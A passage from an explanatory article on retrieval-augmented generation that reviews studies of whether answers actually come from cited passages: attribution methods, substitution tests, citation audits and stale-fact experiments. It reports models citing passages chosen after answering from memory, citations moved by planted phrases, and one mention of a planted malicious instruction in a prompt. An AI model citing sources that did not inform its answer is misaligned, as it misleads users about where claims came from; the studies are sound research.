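| Fitted weight (change in log-odds) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

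The Shapley value is 0.4 for each page, because whichever page is added first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. The fitted weights are for the case where all four combinations of pages count equally and LASSO applies no shrinkage. Both methods detect that the pages matter, which leave-one-out misses.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three datasets. Removing its highest-scoring sentences lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those picked by other methods, such as the model's attention weights or the similarity between sentence and answer. When the text contained a planted malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But ContextCite is itself based on removing text, so the first test shows that it predicts the effect of removal, not whether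 the model would have given the same answer from memory.

Attribution of this kind also shows that a passage's rank is a poor guide to how much the generator uses it. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, estimated Shapley values for three open generators. The generators often ignored the top-ranked passage or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. With three passages per question, one or the other happened in over 70% of queries in some set-ups.

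In agentic search, removing a document can change the searches that follow. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests this by deleting one document an agent has read and replaying the search from that point. The document's score combines how much its removal worsens the final answer, reduces the needed evidence found by the next query, and lengthens the search. Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between this score and a static measure of the document's usefulness was −0.026. A document can matter because it contains the name that the agent searches for next, even if it has no information about the final answer.

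### Placebos

Any edit to a prompt does more than remove a fact. It can shorten the text, shift the later passages or leave a sentence that no longer makes sense, and the answer may change for those reasons. Medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo to separate the drug's effect from the effect of being treated. The equivalent for a RAG system is an edit of the same size that leaves the answer in place:

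effect = change after removing the answer − change after removing other text of the same length

In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li and colleagues applied this comparison to passages that a language model had rewritten. When Qwen2.5-7B read the rewritten HotpotQA passages, masking the answer lowered F1 by 40.7 points and masking random words lowered it by 12.5, which leaves an effect of 28.2 points. The 40.7-point drop alone would have overstated the effect by almost half. With GLM-4.7 as the reader, the drops were 65.3 and 1.2 points, so subtracting the effect of random masking made little difference. Across twelve such runs, the effect was between 28 and 64 points.

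The placeholder used for the missing words can change the result. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that need several articles, Li and colleagues masked the answers in the rewritten passages. With the usual placeholder, F1 was still 4.12 points higher than with the original passages, which suggests that rewriting helps even without the answer. With four other placeholders, F1 was 3.33 to 7.81 points lower than with the original passages, which suggests that it doesn't. The placebo comparison avoids most of this problem because both edits use the same placeholder, but it doesn't catch paraphrases. For example, masking "Tuesday" on the Harwick page would leave a phrase like "the day after Monday" untouched.

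A whole passage can also serve as a placebo. When Jain and Vedam replaced the chosen passage with one that didn't support the answer, Qwen-3 8B got 27% right, almost the same as the 28.5% after removal. So the shorter prompt probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Adding a second copy of the passage left accuracy at 58.5%. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) goes further and matches its placebo edits in length and position. For Harwick, the placebo would replace the visitor page with an equally long text about the harbour, in the same place in the prompt.

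### With and without the passages

The contrast test compares two extremes, all the passages and none. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, calculated the perplexity of an answer with no context, P_E, and with the context, P_C, and turned the ratio into a score between −1 and 1:

ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r = log( P_E / P_C )

The score equals (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C), where P_E is the average word perplexity of the answer with no context and P_C is the same average with context. Both averages leave out words like "the" and words that already occur in the question, since the context would hardly affect them. In one example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. The average perplexity of "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist" is about 3,978 with no context and 186 after a sentence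 about an American scientist who designs proteins, so the score is 3,792 / 4,164 = 0.91. A nonsense sentence, used as a placebo, gets a score slightly below zero, and a sentence about an English footballer named David Baker gets −0.94.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applied the contrast to single sentences:

gap = average over the sentence's words of [ log P( word | passages, text so far ) − log P( word | text so far ) ]

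A small gap suggests that the passages don't support the sentence. Researchers often evaluate scores like this by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. On RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers, the gap had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on which model calculated it. A large language model that judged each sentence did better, but used about 47 times as much computation as the smallest of these models. The gap did worst on short factual answers, which the scoring model could often produce from memory.

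In both studies, one model wrote the answers and another calculated the probabilities. Vankov and colleagues, for example, used the small Llama 3.2 1B to score answers by GPT-4o. Their score therefore measures how much the passage helps Llama predict the answer. That is a reasonable sign that the passage supports the answer, but only indirect evidence about what GPT-4o did with the passage.

Other versions compare all the words the model might have written, instead of only the word it did write. If P and Q are the probabilities of every possible next word with and without some text, and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

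JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses it in a leave-one-out test, which removes one sentence at a time and picks the one whose removal changes the model's predictions most.

### Changing the fact

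Substitution makes the text disagree with the model's memory, so the model has to answer from one or the other. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used it to measure how often the claims in RAG answers come from memory. They took 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with answers of a few sentences, and gave six open models five passages per question. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again.

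If the new answer contained the false number, they counted the claim as coming from the passages. If it contained the old number, they counted the claim as coming from memory, since that number was no longer in the passages. For example, the passages for one question now gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1037 and cited two of the passages. They discarded most other cases.

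| Model | From memory / decided | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 / 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 / 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 / 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 / 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate is p = 35 / 426 = 0.082. The interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" when p is close to 0:

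( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With n = 426 and z = 1.96, this is (0.0867 ± 0.0265) / 1.009, or 6.0% to 11.2%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which claims were sampled, not for variation in the false numbers, which the team chose once for each run.

The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, probably because larger models have memorized more, although the differences between 3B, 7B and 14B could be chance. The model family matters at least as much, since Llama-3.1-8B has almost twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B. These results don't show whether the trend continues beyond 14 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues left out closed models because some of their other measurements need word probabilities, which aren't available for those models. But substitution needs only an edited prompt and a second answer, so others could run it on any current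 model.

The size of the edit has a large effect:

| Change to a year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may be right to reject a passage that moves an event by 150 years. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the quantity as resistance to contradicting evidence, and think the smallest edits come closest to measuring where claims come from. The rate also depended on the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Changing the number of passages from one to ten made no significant difference.

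### Do the other tests find the same claims?

The substitution test requires a second answer for every fact, and someone has to choose which fact to change. One of the other scores would be more convenient if it could pick out the same claims. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on identical claims, using the results of the substitution test as the correct labels. They reimplemented the methods, most of which come from earlier work on other problems. The AUROC here is the probability that a method rates a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages.

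| What the method measures | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Contrast with and without passages, at the disputed word (two methods) | 0.79 |
| The same contrast, over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing passages or keeping only some (four methods) | 0.59–0.67 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin's comparison of two answers | 0.46 |

The team also ran the original ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random removals per claim. It reached 0.507, which is no better than guessing.

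Scoring only the disputed word helps because averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the signal. Suppose the passages raise the log probability of "Tuesday" by 1.8 and don't affect those of the other eleven words in the sentence. The average increase is 0.15, which small random changes in the other words' log probabilities can hide. But a detector in ordinary use doesn't know which word is in dispute. When Abbas and colleagues scored every suitable number in each answer and took the most suspicious, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

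Removal does worse partly because the other passages often contain the same number. Abbas and colleagues also suggest that removing a passage tests something different from changing it. Changing the visitor page from Tuesday to Wednesday tests whether the generator follows the text or its memory, while deleting the page takes away support for Tuesday without offering another day. *SelfCite* (2025), a method for training models to cite better, combines necessity, meaning how much the answer suffers without a passage, with sufficiency, meaning how well it holds up with only that passage. In the comparison, necessity averaged 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67.

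Abbas and colleagues explain the failure of entailment checks this way: a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. This explanation is sound for ordinary passages, but in one version of the experiment the checker read the cited passage after the edit. The cited passage then contained the claim's number for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. A careful reader could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, yet the AUROC was 0.53. So at least part of the failure lies with the checkers, which seem to miss a changed number when the passage is on the right subject. Four different entailment models did about equally badly.

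### What the model knew and what it used

Even the best signal in this comparison can't show whether a generator used a passage it didn't need. Suppose one generator has no information about the Harwick museum from training and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.15 without passages and 0.95 with them. A second generator learned the closing day in training and gives it 0.90 without passages and 0.95 with them. The log probability rises by 1.85 in the first case and by only 0.05 in the second, so the contrast marks the second generator's answer as suspicious. But the second generator may well have copied the day from the visitor page, and the numbers would look the same if it had ignored the page.

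Abbas and colleagues split the claims of Qwen2.5-7B according to whether the model could produce the number without any passages.

| | Claims | Kept the old number after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce it without passages | 220 | 13.2% |
| Could not | 205 | 2.9% |

Knowing the number made the model more than four times as likely to keep it, which is why the contrast works at all. But the model's number changed with the passages for 191 of the 220 known claims, and a detector that relies on what the model knows will tend to flag those claims too. The AUROC was only 0.65 among the known claims, where the distinction matters most, compared with 0.81 among the others.

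Signals that use only the probabilities with the passages present did not help, with AUROCs close to 0.5 for five of the six models. Once the visitor page is in the prompt, both generators assign a high probability to "Tuesday", and that probability does not indicate its source.

No method was accurate enough for flagging claims to readers if a false alarm is as bad as a missed claim. In that case, more than half of the flags must be right, and the best share that Abbas and colleagues reached was 45%, with Qwen2.5-14B. If a missed claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, the share must exceed 1 / (1 + c). Flagging would therefore be worthwhile for Qwen2.5-14B if a missed claim were three times as bad, but it gained little or nothing for the other five models.

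### How substitution tests go wrong

An earlier version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles. The text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, but a model that answered "2016" could have taken it from the title. The protocol wrongly counted such answers as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues discovered this when people checked a sample of the labels. For 31% to 95% of the claims labeled as coming from memory, depending on the model and dataset, the old number still appeared in a title or in the question.

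| Model, on ASQA | Titles unchanged | Titles changed too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3% | 15.7% |

The corrected test also leaves out questions that contain the number. The error roughly doubled the rates, and other experiments that replace names or dates can have the same problem. On a web page, the old value could also remain in a caption, a link or the date line, or in a form that a simple word search misses, such as "Tue" for "Tuesday".

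Models can also flag the edit. When the passages gave 2029 as the year of the last season of *Jersey Shore*, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, or 25.7% of its records, its answer included the false number, the number from memory and an objection to the source. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this, and Llama-3.1-8B did it five times. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passages because they contain the false number. Leaving them out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. There were still 43 such cases with edits of two to five years, so absurd dates don't account for all of them.

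This kind of objection may be the best response available for the reader, but it complicates the experiment because one score now combines plain copying with copying that comes with an objection. Three people who judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the labels had the same difficulty. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, they attributed the answer to memory while the protocol attributed it to the passages, and in 15 of those 18 the model had followed the passage while objecting to it.

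Between 19% and 24% of the records were discarded as undecided because the new answer contained neither number. If 20% of a model's records are undecided and 8.2% of the rest come from memory, the share of all records that come from memory could be anywhere from 6.6% (if none of the undecided ones do) to 26.6% (if all of them do). Neither extreme is likely, but the published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

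The test also covers only numbers. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained a number that the team could change, compared with 16.5% on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, and 21.8% on QAMPARI, which asks for lists. Qwen2.5-7B kept the old number in 4 of 89 decided cases on ELI5 and 3 of 124 on QAMPARI, too few to compare with ASQA. The test would have left out the Harwick closing day. Days and names are harder to replace automatically, and models may keep an old day or name more or less often than an old year.

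Finally, a generator may keep its answer after an edit even if it originally copied that answer from the passage. It might copy "Tuesday" from the visitor page on the first run, then still answer "Tuesday" when the page is edited to say "Wednesday", because the edit conflicts with its stored memory. The protocol would wrongly attribute the first answer to memory.

### The claims that did follow the text

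Between 84.3% and 98.8% of the decided claims changed when the text changed, and the other 1.2% to 15.7% did not. For Qwen2.5-7B, 391 of 426 changed. Some of the changed answers were absurd. With 1967 in the passages, the model wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967. This error is strong evidence that the passages determined the year.

The 191 known claims that changed are the most informative, because the model could have repeated a number it was able to produce without the page. In the original run the page and the model's memory agreed, so nobody can tell which one supplied the number. This matters little for tracking, because sensitivity concerns what the system would answer if the text were different, and the experiment shows that directly. In the chain from fact to answer, the link from the selected passages to the answer therefore held for most of these models'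 claims that the test could decide.

The result held under favourable conditions, however. The retriever had returned passages containing the fact, and the edit changed every copy, so the passages agreed on the new number. The result also doesn't show which passage the model used. An experimenter could find out by giving each passage a different value, such as Wednesday on the museum's page, Thursday on the tourist board's and Friday in the newspaper. The day in the answer would then identify the passage. But the passages would now conflict, and a generator may use conflicting passages differently from passages that agree.

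## Does a citation show where an answer came from?

Someone who asks about the Harwick museum can't edit the passages and run the model again. They usually get an answer with a citation, such as "The museum shuts on Tuesdays" followed by a number that links to the visitor page. That page may merely agree with what the model already had in memory, though it's natural to assume the model found the closing day there.

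### Support and influence

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the system also retrieved that document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that supports this. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the passage. If the model answered from memory and then picked the passage because it agreed, the output is identical, but the citation is correct and unfaithful. This second process, which they call post-rationalisation, can also produce wrong citations, such as one to a passage about Berlin's night-life that happens to contain the word "Berlin".

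The related distinction between corroborative attribution (which sources support an output) and contributive attribution (which sources influenced it) comes from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). That paper defined contribution by how the output would differ if the model had trained without a given source, whereas ContextCite applies the distinction to text in the prompt.

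A citation to the Harwick visitor page can therefore go right or wrong in two separate ways:

| | The page influenced the claim | The page did not influence the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | The model takes "Tuesday" from the page and cites it | The model remembers "Tuesday" and cites the page because it agrees |
| The page doesn't support the claim | The model misreads the page and writes that the museum opens only on Tuesdays | The model remembers "Monday" and cites the page because it is about the museum |

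### Standard scores measure the rows

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) applied a test called attribution to identified sources, in which annotators judge a model's output against a source document. As Worledge and colleagues summarise it, annotators check that the output makes sense on its own, then ask whether "According to this source" could truthfully go in front of it.

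People are slow, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which an entailment model judges the citations. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) gives its two measures in words that amount to this:

citation recall = sentences that their cited passages entail / all sentences

citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence / all citations

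Suppose a system writes, "The museum shuts on Tuesdays and is free on Sundays." It cites the visitor page, which gives both facts, and the tourist board's page, which gives only the free Sundays. ALCE scores recall as 1 but precision as 0.5, because it treats the second citation as redundant when the visitor page alone supports the whole sentence and the tourist board's page does not. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case like this and objects that the extra citation is reasonable. The ALCE paper acknowledges that its entailment model can't detect partial support, which makes its precision scores lower than those of human judges.

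Better entailment models could fix such errors, but the scores would still measure only whether the cited pages support the answer. Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for pages to attach to it. Wallat and colleagues call citations added this way unfaithful by design, yet such citations can score perfectly on both measures.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ for post-rationalisation. Cohere trained this 104-billion-parameter model to answer from retrieved text. For each question from Natural Questions, the model read five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then copied a cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and ran the model again. The phrase alone states no fact, so they took a citation to that passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

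| Passage that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. However, that figure measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, and ordinary passages don't contain planted phrases. It also excludes the roughly one-third of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

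Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

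When Khan and Bhuyan added the phrase to a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which are all based on Wikipedia. It moved for only 2.9% on RAGTruth's web text. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57% for Command R+, because the prompts differed and Khan and Bhuyan kept every claim in the count.

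The researchers also checked what happened without the planted phrase. This mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the phrase and 100% of the time without it. The second figure was 100% because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the rate was 11% to 20% with the phrase and almost zero without it.

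Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory. Qwen may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and then chosen the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more innocent explanation, that a model told to cite the passages may cite the altered one because it does contain the words. Still, a citation that moves to a cartoon while the answer stays the same is poor evidence of where that answer came from. Abbas and colleagues got more direct evidence with a substitution test, which revealed cited numbers that the models had kept from memory.

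Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to improve citing. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen with three search agents that other teams had trained from it, mainly by rewarding right answers. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference, and in the other the agent was 3.0 percentage points worse. An improvement of about seven points would probably have shown up. But the agents had been trained to search for themselves, and in this test they had to use five fixed passages.

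### Inside one model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to find out what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. They gave it PopQA questions, each with one short document, and told it to cite the document only if it used information from it. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", while the distractor stated a fact about something else. At the end of the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. They then copied internal states between the two runs and calculated:

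score = (preference after patching − preference with the distractor) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the distractor)

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for a citation, and 0 means that it had no effect.

An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and later parts of the network carry the result to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the model's state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Many attention heads and feed-forward sublayers in the middle of the network also contributed. Disrupting some heads individually removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single head could restore most of it. The state at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

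From this, van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and relies heavily on matching names. Their interventions fit that account. Strengthening the parts that promote citing by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Weakening the parts that citing needs removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

The evidence that citing and answering are separate processes is incomplete, because van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces the answer and so could not check how far that process overlaps with citing. Their documents may also have encouraged name matching. If only the relevant document mentions Uganda, the model can decide whether to cite by matching the name alone. A harder test would use a distractor such as "Uganda borders Kenya", which has the right name but not the answer. They studied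 one model with one document at a time, so larger systems may cite differently.

### What audits of answer engines find

Auditors of commercial products usually can't edit the pages those products retrieve or inspect the models, so they check whether the cited pages support the answers. An early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), found that 74.5% of citations from four search engines supported their sentences. Newer products don't all do better. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited answer engines and deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another evaluation, with figures from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

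*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports 98,020 judgements of claims in 7,491 AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. In 6.98% of the judgements, no cited source mentioned the claim. In 2.66% a source contradicted it, and in 1.39% the sources disagreed with each other. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because Google takes weather figures from live feeds and the cited weather pages had often changed before the auditors saved them.

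In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much worse results for health questions. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions and checked 12,175 cited statements with a classifier, which found support for only 47.1%. The classifier was stricter than people, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. The questions were often long and complex, which may explain part of the gap between the two audits. The audits also judged support differently.

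Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate by physicians' standards (the correlation was 0.01), and those without citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from memory, or write an answer and then look for matching pages, but they note that they can't tell from their data. The scoring may also explain the lack of correlation, because 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, and an overview can leave out a vital warning while supporting everything it does include.

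### Choosing citations by their effect

*SelfCite* trains a model to cite the sentences that affect its own output. Let r be a statement, C the whole text in the prompt and E the cited sentences. The reward is the sum of necessity and sufficiency, each measured in log probability:

reward = [ log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E) ] + [ log P(r | E) − log P(r | C) ]

The two log P(r | C) terms cancel, which leaves

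reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

Suppose "The museum shuts on Tuesdays" has a probability of 0.8 given only the visitor page and 0.1 given everything else. The reward for citing that page is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the tourist board's page also gives Tuesday, the probability might be 0.8 even without the visitor page, and the reward for citing the visitor page alone would be 0. Citing both pages raises the reward again. If the model knows the closing day from training, the reward is close to 0 for either page, so it is little help in choosing which to cite.

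The team started with LongCite-8B, a model trained to cite individual sentences in long documents. In one version, the model proposed ten citations for each statement and the software kept the one with the highest reward. In another, the team used these choices to train the model further.

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Choosing among ten citations | 77.5 |
| Further training | 77.9 |
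| Further training, then choosing among ten | 79.1 |

This F1 combines citation recall and precision, with GPT-4o judging whether the cited text supports each statement. The 5.3-point gain therefore means that the citations support the statements better. *SelfCite* may also have made the citations more faithful, since its reward is based on causal effect, but the experiments did not score faithfulness separately. A fair test would change the facts in the cited sentences and see whether the statements change too.

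The result suggests that influence and support often go together when the answer lies in a long document in the prompt. They may go together less often for well-known facts, which the model can produce from memory. Khan and Bhuyan propose a different kind of training, in which a model loses reward whenever its citation follows a planted phrase, but they have not tried it.

### If the reader can check the claim, does its origin matter?

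Many readers may not expect a citation to show where an answer came from. A historian might remember the date of a battle and then look up a book to cite for it. Readers can use the book to check the date, even though the historian didn't get it from there. On this view, a citation serves to make a claim verifiable, which is what Liu and colleagues ask of a search engine. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and make it easy to check.

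This is a good defence of using citations to check individual claims. If the visitor page gives Tuesday and is up to date, someone planning a trip doesn't need to know whether the model read it. Checking also catches the worst planted citations, since anyone who opens the page about the Batman cartoon can see that it is the wrong source.

The defence works less well when people don't open the links. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely check AI Overviews against their sources and trust answers more when they have citations. An unsupported citation is worse for these users than no citation, because it raises their trust in an answer they are unlikely to check.

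Other uses of citations require that the cited pages influenced the answer, even when every page supports its claim. Someone who maintains the Harwick corpus may want to know which page to correct after a wrong answer, and correcting a page that the model cited but didn't use may not change the answer. Paying authors for their contribution to an answer also requires knowing which texts influenced it.

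Even a careful reader can be misled when the sources disagree. Suppose the corpus contains both the March page, which says Tuesday, and the April page, which says Wednesday. A model that learned "Tuesday" in training can cite the March page because it matches, and a reader who follows the link will find the claim confirmed. The citation is correct in the sense used by Wallat and colleagues, but the reader can't tell from it that the April page exists.

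## When a fact changes in the world, does the answer change?

Someone who runs the system can test whether its answer changes by asking the same question with the March copy of the page in the corpus and again with the April copy. The test is needed because a citation to the March copy doesn't show what the system would have answered with the April one. "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks," the 2020 paper that introduced RAG, reports a test of this kind in which the whole of Wikipedia was swapped.

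### Swapping one Wikipedia for another

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* reports an experiment on 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The researchers asked the model questions like "Who is the President of Peru?" using a Wikipedia index from each date, without changing the model's weights.

| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader | Neither (the remainder) |
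|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% | 20% |

This experiment directly tests whether the answers track the corpus. The questions and weights stayed the same, so only the text could have changed the answers. A system that answered purely from memory would have named the same leader with both indexes and been wrong with at least one of them. The new index also included whatever updates Wikipedia's editors had made, including changes to titles and phrases like "former president", which an artificial edit can easily miss. The editors made those changes because the world had changed, so the experiment also covers the step from the world to the corpus.

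The 12% of answers that were out of date even with the newer index could have come from the model's memory, or from pages that still mentioned the previous leader. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

The four figures also describe groups of questions, while sensitivity has to be judged one question at a time. A system tracks who is president of Peru only if it names the right person with each index. The share of questions answered correctly with both indexes must lie between 38% (70 + 68 − 100) and 68%, and the published figures don't narrow it further. With 82 questions, the 70% and 68% are themselves each uncertain by about ten points.

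### Old and new pages in one corpus

Each index held Wikipedia from a single date, but most real collections keep old pages alongside new ones, like the March and April copies in Harwick. For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built such a corpus from monthly copies of Wikipedia, with questions about facts that had changed between copies.

BM25 returned a current page among its top five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%, so it did not favor the newer text. Lowering the scores of older pages cut the share of questions with an outdated page to 49.5%, but also cut the share with a current page to 70.2%. A reranker didn't help either. With the embedding model BGE-M3, it raised the share of questions with a current passage in the top five from 73.1% to 77.5%, and the share with an outdated passage from 55.1% to 56.8%. These models learned to score relevance, and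 both the current and outdated passages are relevant.

The generator therefore often has to choose between passages. Ouyang and colleagues put today's date and each passage's last modification date in the prompt, and told the model to prefer the most current information. The table shows the share of correct answers when the prompt held three passages, always including the current one.

| Other two passages, and order | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
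|---|---|---|---|
| Two irrelevant, by relevance score | 93.0% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| One outdated and one irrelevant, by relevance score | 81.1% | 66.9% | 54.5% |
| One outdated and one irrelevant, newest first | 88.4% | 70.2% | 41.4% |
| One outdated and one irrelevant, oldest first | 73.5% | 62.0% | 63.9% |

Replacing an irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered scores by 12 to 23 points. The order of the passages also mattered a great deal. Llama-3.1-70B did best with the newest passage first and Qwen2.5-7B with the newest last, which suggests that they were choosing partly by position rather than by date. The models are from 2024. The outdated pages were earlier versions of the same articles, so the old and new versions were probably harder to tell apart than a museum's page and an old forum post would be.

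Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ran a more controlled version of this comparison. They gave each model four numbered statements and a rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. When the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% and 87.8%, respectively. In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete value.

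The models may have favored the obsolete statements because they matched the models' memory, not because they were older. In this benchmark the old values are often true and the new ones invented. One question gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the old author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and Thomas Kyd as the new one, so a model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on memory. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the order of the statements for half the questions would separate the two explanations.

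Software that tries to solve this by retiring old entries when new ones arrive can still fail. *STALE* (2026) examined LightMem, a system that stores and updates notes for an AI agent. When new evidence came in, the three stored notes that LightMem recalled included the old version 60.5% of the time. LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for an update, so the rest stayed in the store alongside the new versions.

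Researchers also disagree about whether changeable facts are harder to correct through the prompt. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) compares two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. One found that new passages were less likely to change a model's answers about changing facts than about fixed ones. But it measured changeability by the number of Wikipedia edits, and many of the facts it classed as changing had never changed. Neither study tested models with more than 7 billion parameters.

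### How memory hides a failed search

Most benchmarks ask about facts that were the same when the generator was trained. A model can then answer correctly after a failed search, and nobody sees the failure in the score. A calculation with invented figures shows how large this effect can be. Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the right passage, a the accuracy with that passage, and m the accuracy without it:

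accuracy = r · a + (1 − r) · m

Suppose r is 0.8. On unchanged facts, the generator is right 97% of the time with the passage and 70% of the time without it, when it can still answer from memory. On changed facts, it sometimes gives the old answer, so it is right 90% of the time with the passage and 5% of the time without it.

| Right passage retrieved | Accuracy on unchanged facts | Accuracy on changed facts |
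|---|---|---|
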